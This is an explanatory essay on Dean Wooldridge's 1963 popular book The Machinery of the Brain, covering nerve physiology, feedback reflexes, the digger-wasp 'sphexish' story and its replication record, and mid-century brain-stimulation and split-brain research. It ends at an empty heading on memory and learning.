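# Dean E. Wooldridge's The Machinery of the Brain (1963) and its comparison of brains with computers

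## Wooldridge, his book and the nervous system as a signalling machine

*The Machinery of the Brain* is a survey of brain research for general readers by Dean E. Wooldridge, an American physicist and missile-industry executive. McGraw-Hill published it in 1963, in cloth at $5.95 and in paperback at $2.95, and advertised the 252-page book as a "nonmathematical and nontechnical" account of the field. In it, Wooldridge also compared the nervous system with computers and with automatic control systems such as thermostats and autopilots. His article on the brain and memory, *Man's mysterious memory machine* (1963), ran in the June issue of *Harper's*.

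The twelve chapters of Wooldridge's *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) move from single nerves to thought. The first covers electricity in nerve fibres, and the second covers how the fibres are connected, or their "schematic diagram" in the chapter's title. The third is on "peripheral data processing" and the fourth on "automatic control circuits". The fifth, on the "permanently wired-in" behaviour of lower animals, contains a passage about a digger wasp. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the long history of its later use. The next chapters cover brain waves and epilepsy, the control centres of emotion and consciousness, personality and speech, memory, and, in two chapters, learning. The last chapter is "Computers and the Brain", but the engineering vocabulary starts in the title of chapter two. G. D. McCann, who reviewed the book in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, took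 the early material on reflexes and control as groundwork for the later chapters on the human cortex, which McCann considered the real subject.

Wooldridge was born in Oklahoma in 1913, the son of two telegraph operators, and took a doctorate in physics at Caltech in 1936. He spent the next ten years at Bell Laboratories. Stenbit (2008), in the memorial tribute *Dean E. Wooldridge*, credits the group he led there with the first airborne computers. In 1946 he moved to Hughes Aircraft, where he and his Caltech classmate Simon Ramo built up the company's work on radar, computers and guided missiles. The two left in 1953 to found the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, which directed the development of the US Air Force's intercontinental ballistic missiles. After a merger the firm became TRW, and Wooldridge was its president until he retired in 1962, aged 49. He then became a research associate at Caltech.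 He told Lillian Hoddeson, in the 1976 interview *Dean Wooldridge*, that he had never meant to remain an executive for life, and that his interest in the brain had probably grown out of communications and computer technology. He had no formal training in the subject, and Scully and Cohen (2009), in the memoir *Dean Everett Wooldridge*, say that he learned it by reading the main contributors in a rented office on Sunset Strip. They also list a science-writing award among his honours.

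### The nerve impulse

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. These signals are nerve impulses, brief electrical pulses that occur at full size or not at all. In a customer review on ThriftBooks' page for *Machinery of the Brain*, a reader who had read the book in 1963 as a young nuclear engineer remembered learning that a nerve's command to a muscle is a stream of pulses, and that each moves as a wave front at which the ratio of sodium to potassium changes. One reader's memory is weak evidence for the book's wording, but it fits the physiology of the time.

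That physiology was new. Brodey and McCulloch recount in *The Biological Sciences* that electronic amplifiers opened the study of single nerve cells only around 1930, and that microelectrodes carried it further. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley of Cambridge made the decisive measurements on the giant nerve fibres of the squid. According to the Nobel Prize site's *Speed read*, these fibres are almost a thousand times thicker than human ones, thick enough for an experimenter to put an electrode inside. Hodgkin and Huxley received a share of the Nobel Prize in 1963, the year Wooldridge's book appeared.

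At rest, the inside of the nerve fibre is about 65 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside. Sodium and potassium ions both carry a positive charge, and sodium is plentiful outside the membrane while potassium is plentiful inside. An impulse starts when a disturbance raises the inside voltage far enough for the membrane to begin letting sodium through. The incoming positive charge raises the voltage further, which lets in more sodium. Within a fraction of a millisecond, this runaway process drives the inside positive. Then the sodium path shuts, a slower potassium path opens, and potassium flowing out restores the resting voltage.

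Meanwhile, some of the current that entered at the active patch spreads along the inside of the fibre and pushes the next patch over its threshold, and the process repeats. The patch behind cannot fire again for a millisecond or so, which keeps the impulse from turning back. Each stretch of membrane supplies its own energy, like a relay station on a telegraph line, so the pulse stays the same size as it travels instead of weakening as it would in a wire.

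Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, turned this into equations. They wrote the sodium current as

I = G × m³h × (V − E)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing, and G is the greatest ease with which the membrane can pass it. The quantities m and h run between 0 and 1. When the inside becomes less negative, m rises quickly and h falls more slowly, so the sodium path opens and then closes by itself. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin Huxley papers* (2022) treats this "dual effect" of voltage on sodium in a chapter of its own. The potassium current has the same form, with a single slow quantity, n⁴, in place of m³h.

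The powers reproduce the shape of both currents, which start with a delay and then rise along an S-shaped curve. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024) explains that Hodgkin and Huxley supposed that several charged particles in the membrane must all move into position before an ion can pass, and that the return of any one of them is enough to block the way. If each of three particles is in position 5 percent of the time, all three are in position together about 1/8,000 of the time. If each is in position 90 percent of the time, the figure is 73 percent. An 18-fold change in each particle therefore makes the path nearly 6,000 times more likely to be open, and that steepness helps give the impulse its sharp threshold.

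Nobody had seen these particles. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) stresses that the 1952 papers did not commit to any particular structures in the membrane and never mentioned ion channels, the protein pores that later research identified. A reader in 1963 could learn exactly how the gate behaved, but not what it was. The electrical account has held up well since, though a rival thermodynamic approach treats the signal as a physical disturbance of the membrane itself. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* (2024) argues that work on each approach has advanced the other, even though the two are incompatible.

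Hodgkin and Huxley also used the equations to calculate the speed of an impulse. For one squid fibre at 18.5 °C, they calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. At the measured speed, an impulse would take 47 milliseconds to travel one metre, roughly the distance from a person's toe to the lower spine. Vertebrate fibres can be much thinner and still conduct faster, because a fatty sheath insulates them and the impulse skips between gaps in it. The fastest of these sheathed fibres reach about 100 metres per second and cover the metre in 10 milliseconds. The thinnest fibres have no sheath, conduct at about 1 metre per second and take a full second, which is why a stubbed toe hurts sharply at first and then, after a pause, aches. An electrical signal in a copper cable would cover the same metre in about five billionths of a second.

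### Synapses and the coding of strength

Wooldridge's second chapter turns from the single nerve fibre to the connections between neurons. John von Neumann, in *The general and logical theory of automata*, had put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about ten billion; later counts for the human brain came to roughly 86 billion. Neurons meet at synapses, where one excites or inhibits another. At most synapses, the arriving impulse stops at a very narrow gap and releases a chemical, which drifts across and slightly changes the voltage of the receiving cell. John Eccles, who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize with Hodgkin and Huxley, had measured these small changes with fine electrodes in the motor neurons of cats' spinal cords.

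In a round-number example of what a synapse can do, the receiving cell fires when its voltage rises 10 millivolts above rest, and each exciting impulse adds 1 millivolt, which fades within about a hundredth of a second. Ten exciting impulses arriving together will fire the cell. If they are spread over a tenth of a second, the cell will not fire, because the early ones fade before the late ones arrive. It will also not fire if three inhibiting impulses, each subtracting 1 millivolt, arrive at the same time as the ten, because the total reaches only 7 millivolts.

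A neuron mixes two ways of handling signals that engineers keep apart. Its output is digital, meaning that it takes only a few separate values (here, impulse or no impulse), but the voltage that determines the output is analog, meaning that it varies continuously. This mixture is one good reason to see the neuron as more than a two-state device, a view whose discussion is included in Garvey (1963), in the collection *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963*. Wooldridge was well placed to appreciate the point, since the National Academy of Engineering named analog computers among his contributions when it elected him in 1977.

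If all impulses in a fibre are alike, a single impulse cannot convey what the signal is about or how strong the stimulus was. What the signal is about depends on where the fibre begins and ends. Scully and Cohen recall experiments in the book in which researchers cut or crossed the nerves to an animal's brain, so that the wiring was wrong but the impulses were normal. The animal went on responding mechanically, with no sign of "awareness" that its perceptions were now the opposite of reality.

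A nerve fibre signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires. Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman had shown in 1926, with a single sensory fibre from a frog's muscle, that a heavier load produces more impulses per second but doesn't change their size. This code is slow because the impulses have to be counted over time. If a fibre can fire up to 200 times a second and the receiving cell counts impulses for a tenth of a second, it gets between 0 and 20, so it can distinguish at most 21 levels of strength. Distinguishing ten times as many would take about a second.

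The code also tolerates errors well. If the message is "20" and one impulse is lost, the count is 19, an error of 5 percent. A computer would more likely send 20 as the binary number 10100, which needs only two pulses instead of twenty, but losing the first would change the message to 4. In *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, Warren McCulloch listed the redundancy of this repetition-rate code among the nervous system's defences against noise, and found it in the nervous structures that determine posture and motion.

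### Processing in and near the sense organs

An engineer would call a sense organ a transducer, a device that turns one form of energy into another. McCann reports that the book covers the receptors for light, touch, smell and taste in these terms before it turns to the interneurons, the cells between the sensory neurons and the motor neurons that drive the muscles. The phrase "peripheral data processing" in Wooldridge's third chapter title implies that the signal also changes on its way to the brain. In the human eye it must, because the eye has over 100 million light receptors but only about a million fibres leading to the brain.

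The simplest operation is pooling. Engineering and Science described Caltech recordings from crayfish in which a single interneuron responded to touch on any hair across half of one abdominal segment. Another responded to hairs on the outer parts of all five thoracic legs. Such a cell fires when something touches the region, but its signal does not indicate exactly where.

Subtraction has a subtler use in the eye of the horseshoe crab, where Haldan Keffer Hartline had found by 1949 that light on one receptor reduces the firing of its neighbours. In a simplified row of six receptors, the left three are in light of strength 100 and the right three in light of strength 50. Each fires at its own light level minus a fifth of the sum of its two neighbours' levels, and the lighting continues unchanged past both ends of the row. The outputs, from left to right, are 60, 60, 70, 20, 30 and 30. The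 light differs across the edge by a ratio of 2 to 1, but the outputs of the two cells at the edge differ by 3.5 to 1, while the cells farther out stay level at 60 and 30. The eye has therefore exaggerated the boundary before any signal reaches the brain.

By 1959 there were more striking examples. Jerome Lettvin, McCulloch and two colleagues found fibres in the frog's optic nerve that fired when a small dark object moved through their part of the scene and stayed quiet when the whole scene moved. This is close to a fly detector, located in the frog's eye. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from cats in the same years, found brain cells that responded best to edges at a particular angle. The ThriftBooks reviewer who praised the book for teaching "how cats see" probably had this work in mind, though he may have meant the cat's retina. The book certainly gave vision a large place. Scully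 and Cohen single out its treatment of the eye and the many experiments on monkeys.

### Feedback in reflexes

In feedback control, a system measures its own output and uses the error to correct it. Wooldridge had spent much of his career on such systems, including guided missiles, which steer by repeatedly measuring how far off course they are. Scully and Cohen note that he used the programming of a guided missile to explain certain functions of the brain. Physiologists had long known feedback loops in the body as reflexes. In the knee jerk, a tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, sensory fibres in the muscle fire, and their impulses cross a single synapse in the spinal cord to the muscle's motor neurons. The muscle then shortens, which undoes the stretch. The impulses travel about half a metre each way at some 80 metres per second, so they spend around 12 milliseconds in transit.

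The pupil of the eye makes a better example, because by 1963 engineers had measured its feedback loop. When more light falls on the retina, impulses run along the optic nerve to the midbrain. Motor fibres carry signals from there, through a relay behind the eye, to the ring of muscle in the iris. The muscle contracts, the pupil shrinks, and less light reaches the retina. The system thus senses the same quantity it controls, the light on the retina.

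In 1957 Lawrence Stark and Philip Sherman measured how strong this correction is. They broke the loop without surgery by shining a beam into the eye so narrow that it passed through the pupil however small the pupil became. The pupil could now react without changing the light on the retina. A small rise in the light, say 10 percent, made the pupil shrink only enough that it would have dimmed an ordinary, wide beam by about 1.6 percent. The ratio of these two changes, 0.16, is the loop's gain. With the loop intact, the rise left after correction is 10 ÷ 1.16, or about 8.6 percent. The pupil is therefore a weak regulator, and most of the eye's adjustment to bright and dim surroundings must happen in the retina.

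The measurements, combined with the control equations, also led to a prediction that the pupil would swing back and forth if its gain were raised. A feedback loop with a long delay does this when its gain is high enough, because each correction arrives after the error has changed. The pupil takes about a fifth of a second to begin to respond, which is long, but its low gain keeps it steady. In 1958 Stark and Tom Cornsweet raised the gain by aiming a fine beam at the edge of the pupil, where the slightest contraction shut out all the light and the slightest widening let it all back in. The pupil began to open and close about once a second and kept doing so, as predicted.

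## The digger wasp and inborn behaviour

The pupil's reflex repeats one kind of correction. Wooldridge's fifth chapter covers longer sequences, in which an animal performs different acts in the right order without having learned them. He used the engineering term "wired-in" for this behaviour, meaning that the animal's inherited nerve connections determine what it does. Wasps are good examples. A digger wasp seals her eggs in a burrow and leaves for good, so her daughters never see her dig or hunt, yet they do both as she did. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham once touched some mud-nesting wasps that were just gnawing their way out of their cells. The wasps were still limp, but they thrust out their stings and aimed them about as well as adults do.

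Reflexes can produce a sequence of acts if each act creates the condition that triggers the next. The sequence works only as long as every act has its usual result, so an experimenter can test for such a chain by undoing a result while the animal is away.

### Forty inspections

The book's best-known passage, on pages 82 and 83, describes a test of this kind. A wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket on the threshold, goes in alone to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. Wooldridge reported that this was once repeated forty times, always with the same result. He wrote that, to a computer scientist, the behaviour "has the earmarks of a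 set of subroutines". A subroutine is a stored sequence of instructions that runs when a given condition calls it.

As a program, the wasp's routine would look like this:

1. Carry the cricket to the threshold and let go of it.
2. Enter the burrow and inspect it.
3. Come out. If the cricket is on the threshold, go on to step 4. If it isn't, find it and return to step 1.
4. Drag the cricket inside.
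5. Lay the eggs, close the burrow and leave.

Moving the cricket sends the program from step 3 back to step 1, and this loop ends only when the cricket stays where the wasp left it. The program doesn't count its passes through the loop or even record that the wasp has inspected the burrow. If it stored that one fact, it could skip step 2 on the second pass, and moving the cricket would send it back to step 1 only once.

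### The source of the story

Wooldridge gave no source for the passage. Keijzer traced it to *The Science of Life*, a popular survey by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which Wooldridge lists among the general references at the end of his chapter. The 1931 edition has the same forty repetitions and almost the same remark that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in. It credits the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. The same paragraph reports that the Peckhams tried the test on an American *Sphex*, which dragged her prey straight in after they had moved it several times.

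Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name. Keijzer argues that the missing name also mattered, because it made the story hard to check for readers in computing and engineering, most of whom had never heard of Fabre.

Fabre's own results were already mixed. He played the trick forty times on one yellow-winged *Sphex*, and the other wasps he tried in her colony were just as persistent, as was the colony's next generation a year later. He then tried a second colony some distance away, where after two or three repetitions a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and took it straight down into her burrow. Her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, at a third site, the trick worked every time.

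Fabre decided that the obstinate wasps were the norm and the others a gifted minority, which is a lot to conclude from so few colonies. In *More Hunting Wasps*, he reports repeating the test on a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, which also went down alone every time. He believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, while the Peckhams were Darwinians who expected variation, so each side had a reason to favour a particular answer.

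### A century of cricket tests

The Peckhams tested a single wasp on three days. On the first, she repeated the visit four times and then dragged her grasshopper in backwards. On the second, she took it in head first after they had moved it four times. On the third, she made seven repeat visits before going in backwards again. One wasp is a small sample, but it is enough to refute a claim about all such wasps. She ended the repetition in two different ways, though she didn't get quicker with practice.

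Later results varied widely between species, according to Keijzer's survey. In a study published in 1941, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends tested *Ammophila*, a related genus that hunts caterpillars. He got up to twenty repetitions before the wasp stopped going in first, let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round, and pulled it down. In 1959 Walter Teschner confirmed the maximum of twenty for that species, but got no more than three or four repetitions from another *Ammophila* species. A single wasp of a third genus repeated the routine fifteen times, then came up so fast that she seized the caterpillar before Teschner could move it.

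Teschner also noted that the wasp may use the visit to turn round as well as to inspect. Some wasps enter head first, turn round inside and come out head first to grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to turn round at the entrance instead, a new manoeuvre for her. This could explain some of the persistence in the older reports. Fabre's *Tachytes*, for example, came back up head first, so she had presumably turned round inside.

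Jane Brockmann ran the most careful version, which she published in 1985 as part of a five-year study. She tested 31 great golden digger wasps, the species the Peckhams had used. Each time a wasp was in its burrow, Brockmann moved the prey to a different one of fifteen spots around the entrance, 2 to 8 centimetres away, in random order. After all fifteen, she put the prey back exactly where the wasp had left it.

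Twelve wasps stayed in the loop, repeating the visit all fifteen times, and ten broke out by dragging the prey in from one of the other spots. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. Her procedure ended at fifteen moves, so nobody knows how many of the wasps that stayed in the loop would have repeated the visit forty times.

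When Brockmann finally put the prey in its normal place, the wasp always drew it in, even after fifteen rounds. This detail favours Wooldridge, since one would expect a subroutine to run its next step as soon as the condition for it was met.

Brockmann called the repeated repositioning and re-entry "almost certainly an adaptive response" to prey that can easily jam in the nest "if pulled in backwards", rather than a sign of stupidity. She also listed six natural reasons why the prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. Her explanation of the repetition is plausible. If, for example, a repeat visit takes ten seconds and a jammed nest means another five hours of digging and hunting, repeating the routine saves time if it prevents a jam more than once in 1,800 visits. The wasp may also have reason to check again for parasites, which could have entered the burrow since its last visit.

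Caterpillars slide down sandy slopes, so the cricket test happens there without an experimenter. Teschner watched his wasp number 91 bring her caterpillar up to the burrow six times and lose it each time as she turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

Lechner (2022) retells a case of more extreme rigidity than the one Fabre described. Two earlier observers, Frisch and Reinhard, plugged the burrows of three wasps in a greenhouse wall and stayed away for several days. When they returned, they found 252 katydids (a kind of bush cricket) in a heap on the floor below. The wasps had kept hunting even though they could not enter their burrows, and had brought back an average of 84 katydids each.

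### Rigidity and mechanism

The wasp passage supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that *Sphex* wasps in general repeat the routine without limit, is false, and the evidence against it was in print long before 1963. The second, that a mechanism comparable to a computer program produces the behaviour, could still be true, because a program can include a condition that ends a loop.

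For example, suppose that a wasp's drive to inspect starts at 100 and falls by a fifth with each visit, and that she inspects only while it is at least 40. She makes her normal visit at 100 and repeats it at 80, 64, 51 and 41. The next value is 33, so she drags the prey in after four repeats, as the Peckhams' wasp did on the first day. If the drive falls by only 2 percent with each visit, the same rule gives 45 repeats, more than Fabre saw before he stopped watching. The two wasps differ only in how fast the drive falls, and both are equally mechanical. If the drive recovers overnight, the wasp will start at 100 again the next day, which would explain why the Peckhams' wasp did not get quicker.

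Nobody has measured such a drive in *Sphex*, but Baerends had a broadly similar theory, which explained an insect's actions by a hierarchy of internal states. Each state allows some acts and excludes others. The state for drawing in prey is low in the hierarchy and allows only a few acts, so a wasp in that state tends to repeat an act but can still switch to another.

Wooldridge's analogy suited the evidence better than the one in his source. Wells, Huxley and Wells had compared the routine to a set of cogwheels, each turning the next and "permitting of no variation". The Peckhams' wasp is a serious problem for that comparison, but much less of one for Wooldridge's, because subroutines run or do not run according to conditions in the input. He could therefore have reported the wasp and kept his analogy.

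The cricket test cannot establish the comparison either. A wasp might stop after four repeats because she has an internal counter, because she is tiring of the visit, or because she is using what the Peckhams called intelligence, and counting the repeats would not distinguish these explanations. A new solution, such as wasp 91's grip on the caterpillar, is harder to explain with a fixed list of steps, but a program that tries variations and keeps what works could produce it. To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to know what happens inside the wasp as well as how often she repeats herself.

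### What wasps keep track of

Keijzer found no cricket test later than Brockmann's. The newer research deals mainly with the wasp's memory, which Baerends had been the first to study. The *Ammophila* wasp he studied feeds several young in separate burrows over a number of days, and she begins a day's work at a burrow by visiting it without prey. Baerends replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change their contents. He found that the contents at this visit determined how many caterpillars the wasp brought, and that the effect could last into the next day.

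Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied this species again, now called *Ammophila pubescens*. A female may keep up to nine burrows at different stages. They offered females a paralysed caterpillar before and after each stage of nesting, and observed "both fixed and flexible responses". Whether a wasp accepted the caterpillar depended strongly on what she had learned by inspecting her young. They also compared gene activity in 34 wasp brains. Inspection differed most from the other stages, with more activity in genes linked to information processing.

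In a 2025 field study, digger wasps took 1.5 percent of 1,293 food deliveries, or about 19, to the wrong nest, according to Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*. Mothers that received larger prey for one of their young delayed its next feeding and started raising other offspring in the meantime. They made mistakes more often when they had more young or when a death changed the feeding order, according to the University of Exeter.

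A program for this wasp would need much more than five steps. It would have to store each nest's position, the time of the last visit and the food delivered so far, and update them after every trip. Baran, Obidziński and Hohol (2025), in *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, propose studying insects with concepts from human psychology, including inhibition (suppressing an automatic response) and updating (revising stored information). In those terms, the cricket test mainly measures inhibition, so a wasp could do badly at it and still remember her nests very well.

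### Sphexishness

Two writers are mostly responsible for the passage's fame. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted it in a 1973 essay on mechanism and responsibility, as an example of behaviour that can be explained mechanically, without reference to beliefs or purposes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter knew it from Wooldridge's later book *Mechanical Man* and quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as legobridge (2020) notes in *Of Wasps and Cubes*. He returned to it in a 1982 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in a 1985 collection, and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. Hofstadter saw this as the opposite of what people feel themselves to be when they talk about their own consciousness.

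Dennett then used the word in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, to describe a common fear that humans are sphexish too, only less obviously, and so not really free. His argument does not depend on every wasp being rigid, because imagining a creature like the wasp in the story is enough to raise the fear. The evidence weakens Hofstadter's contrast more, since a wasp that stops after four repetitions has at least a little of the ability to escape loops, which was supposed to set humans apart.

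Other writers presented the illustration as a general fact about insects. Keijzer quotes one who wrote in 2003 that an experimenter can trick all *Sphex* wasps, and another who compared the wasp to a calculator adding 10 and 10. Writers continued to retell the story after his criticism. *A New, Better BET*, a 2018 paper on the theory of emotions, quotes Wooldridge's passage at length, and NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page, uses the routine as an example of "highly rigid and stereotypic" behaviour.

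Keijzer suggests two reasons for the story's persistence. First, it can support opposite views. Fabre used it to separate insect instinct from the human mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms as well. Second, Fabre's complete control over his wasp may stop readers from seeing it as alive. In a 2003 experiment, people stopped seeing a moving display as alive once they could control it themselves. The first reason fits the story's history well, but the second is still a guess because the experiment used simple displays, not stories about animals.

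## Brain centres, memory and learning

After discussing the wasp, Wooldridge turned to the human brain. The title of his sixth chapter, "Electrical Nature of Conscious Mental Processes: Brain Waves and Epilepsy", amounts to a claim about what consciousness is. *Harper's* indexes his article under "split brain" and "localization of functions", the assignment of particular abilities to particular parts of the brain. The split-brain work came from Roger Sperry's laboratory at Caltech, Wooldridge's institution. The experiments on wakefulness, reward and epileptic patients were the leading research of the period on his chapters' subjects, though he may not have described all of them.

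Researchers had been using electric current to locate brain functions since 1870, when Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied it to the surface of a dog's brain and the legs on the opposite side moved. *The Brain and Behavior*, a 1959 paper, contrasts the "simple, machine-like conception" of the brain held around 1900 with the complex model that later findings required. By 1963, calling the brain a machine had to mean more than that stimulating each point produced a fixed response.

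### Brain waves and wakefulness

Hans Berger, a German psychiatrist, published the first recordings of human brain waves in 1929. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a few tens of millionths of a volt, mostly from the slow voltage changes that synapses produce in large numbers of neurons. In a relaxed person with closed eyes, the voltage rises and falls about ten times a second. When the eyes open, smaller and faster waves replace this rhythm.

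The size of the waves depends heavily on timing. If a million cells each contribute one unit but are out of step, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1,000 units, the square root of a million. If just 1 percent of them fall into step, those 10,000 cells contribute 10,000 units by themselves. Large waves therefore indicate that many cells are doing the same thing at once. In the form of epilepsy then known as petit mal, a child stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on as if nothing had happened. Frederic Gibbs, Hallowell Davis and William Lennox showed in 1935 that large waves run through the brain about three times a second during such a lapse. The child's loss of awareness lasted as long as the pattern did.

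In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that they could switch a cat's brain waves from a sleep-like pattern to a waking one. They lightly anaesthetised cats, whose brains then showed large, slow waves like those of sleep. When they sent a rapid train of weak pulses into the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brainstem, small, fast waves like those of a waking animal appeared all over the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

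The current might have leaked into nearby sensory pathways and roused the brain as a loud noise would. Magoun and three colleagues tested this in 1950 and found that cats could still wake after the sensory pathways in the midbrain were cut, if the reticular formation was spared. Cats with the opposite damage stayed in a sleep-like state, although sensory signals could still reach the cortex. Physiologists concluded that the brainstem maintains wakefulness, and that sensory signals alone cannot. Later research found that arousal depends on several groups of cells rather than a single centre. These groups use different chemical transmitters and lie partly outside the reticular formation.

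Brain waves can also fail to match wakefulness. In 1952 Abraham Wikler gave dogs the drug atropine and recorded the slow waves of sleep while the animals were awake and active. Consciousness therefore can't simply be the waves, though they are a useful sign of the brain's condition.

### Reward and emotion

James Olds and Peter Milner were aiming at Magoun's "sleep-control area" when they began putting electrodes into rats' brains at McGill University in 1953. According to Olds's account on HedWeb's *James Olds*, one electrode missed and landed in a nerve pathway from the rhinencephalon, an old part of the brain connected with smell. The experimenters gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back. They assumed that the current made it curious. The next day they found they could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step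 in the right direction.

The current could have produced some of this behaviour merely by forcing the rat to move, so the experimenters next tested the rat on a T-shaped platform. It learned to turn right for the current and, when they reversed the arrangement, to turn left. If the current had merely forced a movement, the rat would not have switched direction when the reward moved. The experimenters then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put mash at the end of both arms, with the current available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

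Finally, they let a rat press a lever to stimulate itself. It pressed about once every five seconds, or about 360 times in half an hour. After they turned the current off, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some other rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

Psychologists had widely held that a reward works by relieving a need such as hunger. Olds later explained in *Engineering and Science* that the rats challenged this theory, because they worked to turn something on when they had no discomfort to turn off. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956), he concluded that motivation, like sensation, seems to have local centres. Earlier work on cats had hinted at this. In 1936, Erna and Frederic Gibbs made cats purr by electrical stimulation, but at only 3 of more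 than 400 sites, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later got the highest rates of self-stimulation in rats. According to the abstract of *Self-stimulation of the brain*, he also came to think that the reward system has separate parts for drives such as hunger and sex.

Later research casts doubt on the word "pleasure". In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, an important transmitter in these reward pathways, produces the pleasure itself. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes how this view changed when animal experiments that measured immediate reactions to tastes showed that dopamine matters much more for wanting a reward than for liking it. A human case from the 1960s raises the same doubt. According to Scientific American, one of the psychiatrist Robert Heath's patients,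 a gay man whom Heath was partly trying to "cure", pressed his button compulsively but never expressed real contentment. A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour may likewise want the current badly without enjoying it much.

Stimulation could also change how people behaved towards others. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a case in which current at one point in the brain made a normally reserved woman talk more intimately and kiss the hands of a therapist she had just met. Stimulating the same point on another day had the same effect, but stimulating other points did not. The repetition makes coincidence unlikely, though it doesn't show whether the current produced affection directly or only lowered her inhibitions.

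### Penfield's patients

Wilder Penfield, also at McGill, operated on people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. He used only a local anaesthetic, so the patients were awake and could describe what they felt. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* explains that he moved an electrode from place to place until it set off the patient's aura, the sensation that comes before a seizure. He took that spot to be diseased and, unless it was near a language region, removed it. According to *Penfield, Wilder Graves*, he put a small numbered square of paper on each spot that gave an interesting response, so the operations also produced a map of the cortex.

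In the speech areas, the current blocked the ability to find words. One patient could not name a picture of a butterfly while the electrode was in place. As soon as Penfield removed it, the man said "butterfly" and added that he had also tried and failed to think of "moth".

Stimulating the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, gave the most famous results. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* describe a woman who found herself in her kitchen, listening to her little boy playing in the yard and to passing cars that might endanger him. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that such experiences stopped when the current stopped and repeated when Penfield restarted it. In their full results, published in 1963, Penfield and Phanor Perot reported these experiences in only 40 of the 520 patients (about 8 percent) whose temporal lobes Penfield had stimulated.

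These recollections show that local current can produce a detailed experience, true or false, but McGill University goes too far in calling them "proof of the physical basis of memory". Hardly anyone could check whether the events had happened. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, discusses the possibility that the current creates a new mental event, which the patient then mistakes for a memory. The conversation between surgeon and patient may encourage the mistake. Patients could also still remember the experience after Penfield had removed the cortex that evoked it, so the memory was not stored only there.

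### The divided brain

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who had spent decades removing pieces of rats' brains, doubted that memories are stored in particular places. He held that learning depends on the total mass of tissue. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* describes Lashley's thought experiment of slicing off the cortex, turning it through 180 degrees and letting the severed fibres join at random. Lashley expected this to disturb behaviour very little. Sperry, who had worked under him, believed instead that specific neurons and connections matter.

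Sperry's most important test of a connection involved the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had cut it to relieve epilepsy, with so little visible effect that its purpose was a mystery. In experiments first reported in 1953, Ronald Myers and Sperry cut the crossing of a cat's optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. They covered one eye, taught the cat to choose between two shapes, and then switched the cover to the other eye. If the callosum was intact, the cat still chose correctly. If they had cut it, the cat had to learn the task from the beginning, and could even learn to choose the opposite shape with the second eye.

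Human evidence arrived as Wooldridge was finishing his book. In *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man*, Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) reported early tests of a 48-year-old war veteran and found that the results tended to support the findings from animals. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while touch from the left hand goes mainly to the right hemisphere. The patient could name an object in his right hand but not one in his left, and his left hand failed to carry out spoken commands that his right hand carried out easily.

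Researchers have since argued about how complete the division is, partly because some patients with a fully cut callosum could respond with either hand to a signal shown to one hemisphere. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* supports the older account. In its new group of adults, tested one to six years after surgery, every patient with a complete cut did well when one hemisphere handled both signal and response, and poorly when the two had to cooperate. One patient who still had the splenium, the rear of the callosum, showed no division. By 1964 Sperry had found much the same in animals, where a one-centimetre strand at the back was enough for the two sides to share what they saw. Both results favour Sperry over Lashley, since a small set of fibres in the right place served the same function as the whole bundle.

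### Memory and two kinds of learning

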